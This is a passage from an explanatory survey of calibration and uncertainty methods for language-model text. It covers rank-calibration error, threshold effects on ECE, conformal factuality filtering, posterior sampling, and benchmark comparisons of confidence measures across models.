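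A citation to "Huang et al. (2024)" can refer to this paper or to the one by Yukun Huang and colleagues on degrees of correctness. Both appeared at the EMNLP 2024 conference, Xinmeng Huang's in the main proceedings and Yukun Huang's in Findings, a companion volume.

### Why ECE needs a scale and a threshold

ECE normally requires a confidence between 0 and 1 and answers that are either right or wrong. With free text, researchers often have neither, and how they construct them affects the measured ECE.

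In the earlier example, seven of ten samples named Paris, and the semantic entropy was 0.61. An entropy H can be converted into a confidence with the formula e^(−H), which gives 0.54 here, or with 1/(1 + H), which gives 0.62. If answers with this entropy are right 62% of the time, the first formula is off by 8 percentage points and the second is exact, although both rank answers in the same order.

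Quality scores cause a similar problem. ROUGE, a common family of metrics, scores a text from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. To compute ECE, researchers usually choose a threshold and count every text that reaches it as correct. Suppose the ROUGE scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, method A always gives a confidence of 0.6, and method B always gives 0.3.

| Threshold | Texts counted as correct | ECE of A | ECE of B |
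|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Other metrics that need a threshold have the same weakness. When Xinmeng Huang and colleagues computed AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, the text's log-probability scored worse than the other measures at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. In *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one measure could rank at the top or the bottom on a set of conversational questions, depending on the threshold. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgments in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and found that the threshold that best matched those judgments varied between tasks and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were.

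ECE doesn't need the threshold if the confidence is already on a scale from 0 to 1. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* describes a version that compares the average confidence in each bin with the average quality score, treating the confidence as a forecast of the score. An entropy or a log-probability would still need to be rescaled.

### The rank-calibration error

Let U be the uncertainty of a text, and let reg(u) be the average quality of texts with uncertainty u. If quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises, the least uncertain 10% of texts are also the 10% with the highest expected quality, and the same holds for any other percentage. The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures departures from this pattern:

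RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

Here U′ is the uncertainty of another, independently drawn text. For each text, the first probability is the share of texts whose expected quality is at least as high, and the second is the share whose uncertainty is no higher. The RCE is the average gap between the two shares.

Since reg(u) is unknown, Xinmeng Huang and colleagues estimate it by sorting the texts by uncertainty into 20 equal-sized bins. They compare each bin's average uncertainty and quality with those of the other 19. The calculation is easiest to follow with five answers, each in its own bin.

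| Uncertainty | Quality | Others at least as good | Others at most as uncertain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The second and third answers are in the wrong order, so the RCE is (0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.10. RCE depends only on the order, so it would stay the same if the last uncertainty were 300 instead of 30, or if the two misplaced answers had quality scores of 0.50 and 0.51.

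An RCE of zero is perfect, but high values are harder to interpret. If uncertainty varies continuously and is unrelated to quality, the true RCE is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the measure ranks every text in exactly the wrong order. When RCE is estimated from B bins, however, chance differences in quality put a useless measure's bins in random order, so its estimated RCE averages (B + 1)/(3B), or 0.35 for 20 bins.

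### How it relates to ordinary calibration

For answers that are right or wrong, Xinmeng Huang and colleagues prove that every calibrated confidence is also rank-calibrated, and that a rank-calibrated measure can be converted into a calibrated confidence without reordering the answers. The conversion replaces each uncertainty u with reg(u), so in practice it requires labelled data.

The sizes of the two errors are unrelated. For any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has one as its RCE and the other as its ECE. Suppose answers are right 60% of the time whatever the confidence, and the confidences are spread evenly between 0.58 and 0.62. The ECE is only 0.01, even though the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, while the RCE is 0.5. But RCE doesn't detect a useless confidence that is exactly the same for every answer. Both probabilities in the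 formula are then 1 and the true RCE is zero, so the earlier forecaster who always says 17/30 passes this test too.

(Chatterjee and Barber call their estimator based on neighbouring answers "rankECE". Despite the similar name, it estimates ordinary calibration error.)

### What the experiments found

Xinmeng Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, its chat version and GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage containing the answer. GPT-3.5 also wrote titles for 1,000 abstracts of research papers on COVID-19. They compared the confidence a model states with five measures of uncertainty:

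- **Negative log-probability** of the text, which is higher for less probable texts.
- **Semantic entropy** of the sampled answers.
- **Dissimilarity**, which is one minus the average similarity between samples.
- **Number of meanings**, an estimate of how many distinct groups the samples form.
- **Eccentricity**, which measures how widely the samples are scattered on a map built from their similarities.

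The table gives the RCE for GPT-3.5, with a version of ROUGE as the quality score.

| Measure | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Dissimilarity | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.270 | 0.130 |
| Number of meanings | 0.129 | 0.062 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
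| Stated confidence | 0.181 | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.289 |

Negative log-probability, the simplest measure, does best on all four tasks. A text's probability is useless as an estimate of how likely the text is to be correct, as the Curie paragraph showed, but it can still put short answers in nearly the right order. Negative log-probability doesn't do best for every model, though. For the base version of Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it had an RCE of 0.206, while dissimilarity had an RCE of only 0.026.

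The 0.487 for stated confidence on Natural Questions is probably due to ties. If GPT-3.5 gave almost every answer the same confidence, nearly all the bins would tie, which would bring the estimate close to 0.5.

The estimates also depend on the amount of data. When only a fifth of the TriviaQA questions were used, the RCE of negative log-probability rose from 0.038 to 0.061, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.059 to 0.098. The increase looks like the upward bias of ECE on small test sets, with noise putting bins of similar quality in the wrong order. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues nonetheless describe the results as fairly stable, though they acknowledge that the estimator still lacks a thorough statistical analysis.

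RCE can be used for any text with a numerical quality score, though no output in these experiments is longer than a title. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) applies it to longer medical texts.

### The choice of quality score still matters

RCE removes the threshold but still requires a choice of score. To test how much this choice matters, Xinmeng Huang and colleagues repeated the measurements with four automatic scores: two versions of ROUGE, METEOR (which also considers word order) and BERT similarity (which compares numerical representations of the two texts).

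The paper concludes that RCE is relatively stable and cites values between 0.037 and 0.065 for GPT-3.5's negative log-probability on TriviaQA, but those figures match the SQuAD rows of its full results. On TriviaQA, the RCE was 0.038 or 0.039 with three of the scores but 0.146 with METEOR, where dissimilarity and the number of meanings did slightly better than negative log-probability. For the base Llama 2 on SQuAD, the RCE of negative log-probability ranged from 0.072 with BERT similarity, which means it ordered answers well, to 0.419 with METEOR, which is worse than chance.

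Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* how much the choice of grading method can improve an uncertainty measure's apparent performance. When they graded answers by averaging several language-model judges, a measure based on the least probable token in an answer ranked among the top three in 12.5% of their comparisons. They could raise this to 50% by picking the most favourable way of grading. They recommend reporting the average result over several judges, and found that using four judges roughly halved the variation in the estimates.

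Bias in the judge is a bigger problem than random error. Suppose a judge marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, at random. Groups of answers that are right 90% and 60% of the time will appear to be right 82% and 58% of the time. The groups stay in the same order, so the true RCE doesn't change, although estimating it takes more data. But if the judge's mistakes are related to the uncertainty measure, the order can change. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length can link the two. Long texts have low probabilities, and some versions of ROUGE also give them low scores, so log-probability can seem to detect errors when it is partly detecting length. They studied AUROC, but a shared bias like this would distort RCE as well.

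### Recalibrating the order

Platt scaling and other adjustments that preserve the order of the texts can't reduce RCE. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues use histogram binning instead. They sort half of the data into bins by uncertainty and calculate the average quality in each bin. Each new text then gets the average of its bin. If the most uncertain texts turn out to be better than moderately uncertain ones, these averages put them in the right order.

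For GPT-3.5's semantic entropy, again with ROUGE, the RCE fell from 0.059 to 0.026 on TriviaQA, from 0.100 to 0.037 on SQuAD and from 0.113 to 0.063 on titles. The new values are also predictions of the quality score, so the method restores a meaningful scale as well as improving the order. However, it needs labelled examples, and the correction applies to the benchmark they came from.

### Sorting without probabilities

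Without that step, you can't calculate an expected loss from a rank-calibrated measure. With the losses in the earlier example, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 70%. Rank-calibration implies that answers with an uncertainty of 5 are better on average than answers with an uncertainty of 9, but you can't tell from it whether either kind has more than a 70% chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 5% of the time when its uncertainty is low and 1% when it is high is perfectly rank-calibrated.

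Ranking texts by uncertainty is enough for some purposes. An editor with time to check a tenth of a model's texts can check the most uncertain ones, and a system can decline a fixed share of questions, choosing those with the most uncertain answers. Deciding how large that share should be requires knowing how good the answers are.

AUROC also depends only on how the answers are ordered by uncertainty, but it measures how well that order separates right answers from wrong ones, while RCE measures only whether average quality falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose a model gets 52% of the less uncertain half of its answers right and 48% of the other half. Its RCE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.52, barely better than guessing.

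AUROC doesn't have to depend on a threshold either. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) extends it to numerical quality scores. The paper's preferred measure is based on how often the better of two texts of different quality has the lower uncertainty, with more weight given to pairs further apart in the quality ranking. It equals AUROC when answers are either right or wrong, and 0.5 always means no better than chance.

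They recalculated 180 of Xinmeng Huang and colleagues' results and found that how well a measure separates better answers from worse ones is only loosely related to its RCE. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, dissimilarity had more than three times the RCE of negative log-probability (0.126 and 0.038), but the two separated answers almost equally well (0.780 and 0.783). Semantic entropy separated them best, at 0.791.

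Ties may explain much of the difference. Dissimilarity takes its lowest value whenever all the samples agree, so many answers can tie at that value. If half of the bins tie there and the rest are in perfect order, the estimated RCE is about 0.12. The effect of temperature fits this explanation. Samples agree more often at low temperatures, and the RCE of dissimilarity fell from 0.210 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.059 at 1.5. The RCE of negative log-probability hardly changed.

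## Conformal factuality: removing claims until an error rate is guaranteed

Conformal factuality deletes the most doubtful claims from a text. It uses labelled examples to choose the cut-off, so that at most a certain share of outputs, say 20%, still contain an error. It doesn't give each text a probability of being right.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this method. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. For free text, that set would be too large to list, but a vague statement such as "Curie died in France" stands for a set of more specific statements and is true if any of them is. Deleting claims also makes a text less specific, and deleting all of them leaves nothing that could be wrong.

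### From labelled texts to a cut-off

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits each of n texts into claims, and people mark each claim right or wrong.
2. Every claim gets a score, such as the share of other sampled texts that support it.
3. Each labelled text gets a safe threshold, the lowest cut-off for which all the claims scoring above it are right. This is the score of the text's highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
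4. The n safe thresholds are sorted from lowest to highest. If α is the largest acceptable share of outputs with an error, the cut-off is the threshold in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up.
5. In a new text, a program deletes every claim that doesn't score above the cut-off, and a language model joins the rest into prose.

Suppose nine labelled biographies have safe thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The new text is the Curie paragraph, with the eight claims and confidences from the earlier table. Its two false claims are the reason for the prize (0.6) and the place of death (0.7).

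| Acceptable share with an error | Position | Cut-off | What remains of the Curie paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7th | 0.6 | Seven claims, including the false one about Paris |
| 20% | 8th | 0.7 | Six claims, all right |
| 10% | 9th | 0.9 | Two claims: born in Warsaw, discovered radium |
| 5% | 10th | None | Nothing |

The last row is empty because nine labelled texts have no tenth threshold. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 labelled texts.

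The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. The new text has a safe threshold too, though nobody knows it. If the new text comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions when all ten are sorted. So there is an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine labelled thresholds, and in that case the cut-off removes all its errors. In general,

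1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is right) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit requires only exchangeability, meaning that the labelled texts and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Texts meet this condition if the same model writes them all in response to prompts drawn independently from one stream. The upper limit also requires that no two safe thresholds are equal.

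The scores don't have to be calibrated, because setting the cut-off on labelled examples guarantees the error rate. Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the cut-off would then delete many true claims that good scores would keep.

### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions and MATH (competition mathematics). They labelled the claims themselves, checking them with Google. The table shows approximate results when each claim was scored by how many of five other samples supported it.

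| Dataset | Outputs without errors, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

In one MATH problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step and the wrong total, leaving two correct terms and a sum for the user to finish. In biographies, the filter tended to remove dates and other details, and it reduced one athlete's biography to a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

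Later experiments removed much more. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to smaller models writing about eight kinds of topic, also with a target of 80%. The filtering deleted about 80 to 90% of the claims, including more than 80% of the correct ones, and left four or five claims per text. The scores came from token probabilities and only weakly separated correct claims from incorrect ones. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024), filtering GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions with a 90% target kept 24% of the claims. Combining four scores, weighted to preserve as much text as possible, raised this to 39%.

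The target is hard to meet because one false claim makes the whole text count as wrong. If a text has 22 claims whose errors are independent, each claim must be 99% likely to be right for an 80% chance that the text has no errors. With four claims, about 95% each is enough. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried accepting texts in which only a certain fraction of the claims were right, but found that this saved few claims from removal.

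An empty output counts as error-free, so a filter that returned nothing 80% of the time and a false claim the other 20% would meet an 80% target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, recommend also reporting how often any claims remain and whether they are enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets often produced empty answers even when models were given reference documents.

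### The luck of the labelled sample

The 80% in the example is an average over everything that could vary, including which nine biographies someone labels. In practice, a developer labels one sample, computes one cut-off and uses it thousands of times. The share of future outputs without errors under that cut-off is called its realized coverage and may be above or below the target.

With 100 labelled texts and a 10% error limit, the cut-off is the 91st smallest safe threshold. Its realized coverage is the share of all possible texts whose safe thresholds are no higher than the cut-off. If scores are continuous, the position of each labelled text's safe threshold among those of all possible texts is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realized coverage is the 91st smallest of these 100 positions, so it follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction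 and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general form, Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where n is the number of labelled texts, α is the error limit, and l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

This distribution has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of

√(91 × 10 / (101² × 102)) ≈ 0.030,

or 3 percentage points. About 45% of samples would give a realized coverage below 90%, and about 5.5% would give one below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same distinction: the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail determines how often an unlucky sample occurs. Ties between scores can make the realized coverage higher than the Beta distribution predicts but not lower, according to a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

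Labeling more texts or choosing a stricter cut-off reduces the risk. With 1,000 labeled texts, coverage would usually stay between 88% and 92%. With 100, coverage has a 45% chance of falling below 90% if the cut-off is the 91st threshold and about a 2% chance if it is the 96th, but the stricter cut-off deletes more text.

Mohri and Hashimoto used smaller samples. They repeatedly split their 50 texts in half, set the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other. The share of outputs without errors varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 texts.

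### Hard topics can do worse

The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it can hold overall while failing for some users. For example, coverage is 90% if every output is right for 90% of users and wrong for the other 10%. Rubashevskii and colleagues found less extreme differences between topics when they used one cut-off for all eight kinds of topic. With a target of 80%, Gemma 3 12B's coverage was 88% for movies and 65% for artworks. Mistral 7B's coverage ranged from 86% for inventions to 73% for landmarks.

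To fix this, they predict from the wording of the prompt how strict the cut-off needs to be, then apply the conformal step to the adjusted scores. This preserves the overall guarantee even if the prediction is poor. For Gemma, the average gap between a topic's coverage and the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9, without much change in the total amount deleted. But the coverage of individual topics varied more between random splits of the data.

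Cherian and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies, where the error rate under a single cut-off varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their version of the method sets the cut-off so that the guarantee holds within each of several chosen groups. It keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. Because the scores were weak, the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography.

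They also let the error rate vary from prompt to prompt. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The system is designed to keep at least 70% of the claims and report the probability that the remaining claims contain no errors. Those probabilities ranged from 50 to 85% on the medical questions and matched the observed frequencies well. Each text therefore has its own calibrated confidence again, though it applies to the edited version.

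None of these adjustments protects against a change in the source of the texts. Chen and colleagues set cut-offs with labelled outputs from GPT-4 and applied them to text from smaller models. Coverage could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test texts with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled texts restored coverage but left many more outputs empty. A developer who changes the model, or whose users start asking different questions, therefore needs new labels.

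### Steps that depend on one another

Most claims in a biography make sense without the others, so deleting some usually leaves the rest coherent. But the remaining text can still refer to a deleted claim. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered biographies says an athlete pursued sport "despite his condition", although the sentence about his polio was removed. The guarantee also assumes that the model joining the remaining claims neither adds nor drops any.

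Deletion can do more damage in a mathematical solution. Suppose step 2 calculates a slope and step 3 sets "these" slopes equal. If the filter deletes step 2 because of a low score, step 3 may still be true, but a reader can no longer tell what it refers to or why it follows. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter standard: an output is coherently factual if each remaining step can be deduced from the problem, accepted background knowledge and the remaining steps before it.

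GPT-4o first draws a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. The filter then keeps a step only if its score meets the cut-off and all the steps it relies on are also kept. The rest works as before. Each labelled solution has a limit beyond which the filtered version stops being coherent, and the conformal calculation picks a cut-off from these limits.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested this on GPT-4's solutions from the original MATH experiment. They kept close to 80% of the steps at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of the steps at 85% coherent factuality. The original method missed its target under the stricter standard. With a 10% error limit, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer under either method, so the added coherence didn't make the solutions less complete.

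Coherent fragments also helped GPT-4 more when it had to fill in the gaps in its own filtered solutions. With a 5% error limit for the filter, GPT-4's error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent fragments and to 26% with the original kind. With a 10% limit, the rates were 11% and 17%.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies between steps may not be available in practice. If people label the filtered solutions directly, a bad dependency graph doesn't break the guarantee, though it can cause more steps to be deleted. A bad graph is a bigger problem for the cheaper labelling method, in which people judge each step separately and rely on the graph for the rest. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical.

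### Drawing a reliable answer instead of cutting one

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the text intact. It samples several complete answers, discards those with low scores and returns one of the rest at random. This approximates sampling from a posterior distribution, which here is the model's own distribution of answers given a high enough score.

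A language model scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are right, and the answer's score is the product of these scores. If the individual scores were calibrated, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is right. The scores usually aren't calibrated, so the method again uses labelled data to set the cut-off.

Sometimes no sampled answer passes, so the method adds the option of abstaining, which always passes and starts with a weight of 10%. The chance of abstaining depends on how many of the 20 samples per prompt pass.

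| Answers that pass, out of 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of abstaining | 10% | 18% | 31% | 69% | 100% |

To set the cut-off, Emmenegger and colleagues calculate the error rate for each labelled prompt, meaning the chance of returning an answer with an error. They choose the lowest cut-off at which the average error rate, plus a small allowance for the new prompt, is within the error limit. A stricter cut-off can occasionally raise a prompt's error rate by removing a correct answer and leaving a wrong one, so at each cut-off they use the prompt's highest error rate at that cut-off or any stricter one.

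They compared this with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, the filter produced many incomplete solutions once the target reached 60%. As the target rose, the sampling method abstained on the harder problems and kept full answers to the easier ones, so the solutions it returned were more likely to be complete.

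The results for biographies were less favourable. GPT-5.4 rated the sampled biographies as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones, but the sampling method abstained so often that its average rating was lower once abstentions counted. The biographies it returned were also slightly more likely to contain errors. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which counts an abstention as a correct output. If a system abstains half the time and 10% of all its outputs contain an error, 20% of its answers do.

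Posterior sampling suits programs or proofs that would be useless with parts missing, provided the model sometimes gets the whole thing right, while filtering suits texts that are still useful when shortened. Cherian and colleagues show that filtering can also limit other faults, such as toxic content, as long as deleting text never makes the fault worse and an empty output doesn't have it. This excludes omissions, because any deletion can add one. Both approaches need someone to label the examples, and "right" in the guarantee means whatever the labeler accepted. Neither can guarantee an error rate for texts whose claims nobody can mark true or false.

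## How the methods compare: output formats and shared tests

The six methods calibrate different things and have different requirements for the text, so a lower error doesn't show that one method is better than another.

| Method | Event | Required output | Access needed | Judge of correctness | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of correctness (Yukun Huang and colleagues) | The text earns a given score | Text that a rubric or program can score | Samples | GPT-4 or a program | A probability for each score |
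| Reader forecasts (Band and colleagues) | The reader's top answer is right | Text that answers a later question | Weights, or prompts only | Claude, with known answers | A text with hedges |
| Semantic classes | The most common meaning is right | One short answer per reply | Samples | A model, with known answers | An answer and one probability |
| Atomic claims | A claim is true | Text that splits into checkable claims | Samples, or weights for training | A model, with sources | A probability for each claim |
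| Rank-calibration | None, only an order | Text with a quality score | Depends on the uncertainty measure | Usually an automatic metric | A ranking of texts |
| Conformal factuality | No error remains | Text that survives deletions | Samples and labelled texts | People who label examples | A shorter text and an error rate |

A fair comparison requires both methods to give a probability for the same event on the same text. The studies below mostly meet this requirement by comparing ways to get one confidence score for one answer, such as agreement between samples, P(True) and stated confidence. Of the six methods in the table, they test only semantic classes.

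### Long answers that end in a verdict

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* is the largest of these comparisons. Twelve open models wrote 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from seven datasets. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Four methods then assigned confidences to the same stored answers, so chance differences in sampling could not favor any of them.

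Many of the questions were multiple choice. To get long answers to them, the researchers asked about each option separately. Ten times for each option, the model reasoned at length about whether it was right and concluded yes or no. The other questions had numerical answers.

| Confidence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency | Share of the ten samples with the same verdict or number | Close to accuracy |
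| Stated confidence | The model gives a probability | A few high values, mostly unrelated to accuracy |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" for the finished answer | Often near 1, whether right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies a confidence for each token, ignoring alternatives that don't change the meaning | Near 0 for long answers |

The last row repeats the problem with the Curie paragraph, where multiplying 60 fairly high probabilities gave almost zero.

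A second experiment, with up to 20 models choosing lettered options, helps explain the failure of P(True). Instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter in most model families, but not in Mistral's. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and ended up with the same extreme probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options and kept more moderate probabilities. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of confidences, so it can't repair them when they are nearly identical for right and wrong answers.

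The yes/no format makes answer consistency look somewhat better than it is. Suppose seven of ten samples accept an option and three reject it. The benchmark includes all ten answers, seven with a confidence of 0.7 and three with 0.3, and exactly one of the two groups is right. So the accuracy at 0.3 is always one minus the accuracy at 0.7. If majorities are right more than half the time, accuracy will be higher at high confidences than at low ones, even if the confidences are badly miscalibrated.

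The benchmark's main summary metric is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can't detect confidences that are uniformly too high. The calibration plots are better evidence, and answer consistency does well there too, staying near the diagonal.

A bigger limitation is that each confidence applies only to the final answer. A model can reach the right number through a wrong step, and the Curie paragraph has no final answer. The researchers chose checkable final answers so that a judge's mistakes would not be confused with the models' miscalibration. They left out claim-level methods partly because splitting a scientific answer into claims often produced tens or hundreds of trivial ones. They also left out methods that give only a ranking, because the benchmark needs confidences between 0 and 1.

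Nor does agreement between samples give accurate probabilities everywhere, as the overconfidence of the five commercial models in Wang, Xiao and colleagues' tests showed.

### Changing the wording and changing the meaning

A confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should usually move when the answer changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this for ten methods and 11 models on four sets of short-answer questions. They used three scores, for which 1 is the ideal:

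- **Robustness** is one minus the typical spread of the confidences when the instructions are reworded but the answer means the same.
- **Stability** is one minus the typical spread across sampled answers with the same meaning.
- **Sensitivity** is how much further apart the confidences are for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. It compares the most common meaning with the least common one.

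If a method gives 0.8 to every answer that names Paris and 0.5 to every answer that names the French Alps, its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.3.

A method can score well on ordinary calibration measures even if it lacks sensitivity to the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that had perfect information about each question's difficulty but none about the answer. It gave every answer to a question the same confidence, so its sensitivity was zero, yet its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83.

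The table shows results for five of the methods on TriviaQA, averaged over the models. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model generates an answer.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
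| Token probabilities | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Token probabilities after Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(IK) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the ten methods were robust and stable, but few were sensitive. P(IK) had the best average ranking across the six measures in the study, even though it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

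Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, as the two rows for token probabilities show. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.28 to 0.10 and didn't change the AUROC, but sensitivity fell by three quarters. If the original confidences were too far apart for the little information they contained, recalibrating them properly had to bring them closer together. The sensitivity score also ignores direction, so a method scores just as well when it is more confident in the wrong answer. There is some evidence that the differences are meaningful, though, because the sensitivity of P(True) was 0.12 higher when only one of the two meanings was right than when both were right or both were wrong.

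Xia and colleagues left out methods based on agreement between samples because their scores already use several samples, so their test has no result for the most successful method in the long-form benchmark. With seven answers naming Paris and three naming the Alps, class shares would have a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.4. With five of each, sensitivity would be zero.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

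A calibrated model's confidence also falls as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

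Results varied widely between the tests in that average. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes.

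Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so the test needs no judge and avoids the noise of individual outcomes. The models' average confidence that the guess was within one year was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

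Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Models | Average score | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (one of the six) | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

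The reasoning models were much better calibrated, even though their guesses were hardly better. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the groups also differ in size and training.

The preregistration supports the hard-easy effect less than it supports the finding of overconfidence on average. Michael and colleagues compared difficulty across question sets only after seeing the results, and they changed their planned scoring rule for LifeEval. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

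None of the questions required a long answer. If the effect extends to long texts, the same model could look underconfident in biographies of famous people and overconfident in biographies of obscure ones. Its overall calibration error on biographies would then depend heavily on which people were in the test set.

### Two models with the same confidence

Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of calibration between models. Suppose models A and B both give every answer a confidence of 0.9, but A gets 80 of 100 questions right and B gets 60. When every answer has confidence q and accuracy is a, ECE is |a − q|, so A's ECE is 0.10 and B's is 0.30. Their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. A looks much better calibrated, although the two models' confidences are identical.

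Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that comparisons like this confuse knowing more with judging one's own answers better. They propose three comparisons that control for accuracy:

- **Shared outcomes.** Keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong.
- **Reweighting.** Give the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight and its right answers less, until its accuracy matches the other model's.
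- **Shared answers.** Have each model rate both models' answers.

In the example, keeping only the questions with shared outcomes leaves 60 that both models get right and 20 that both get wrong. Reweighting multiplies the weight of A's right answers by 0.75 and the weight of its wrong answers by 2.

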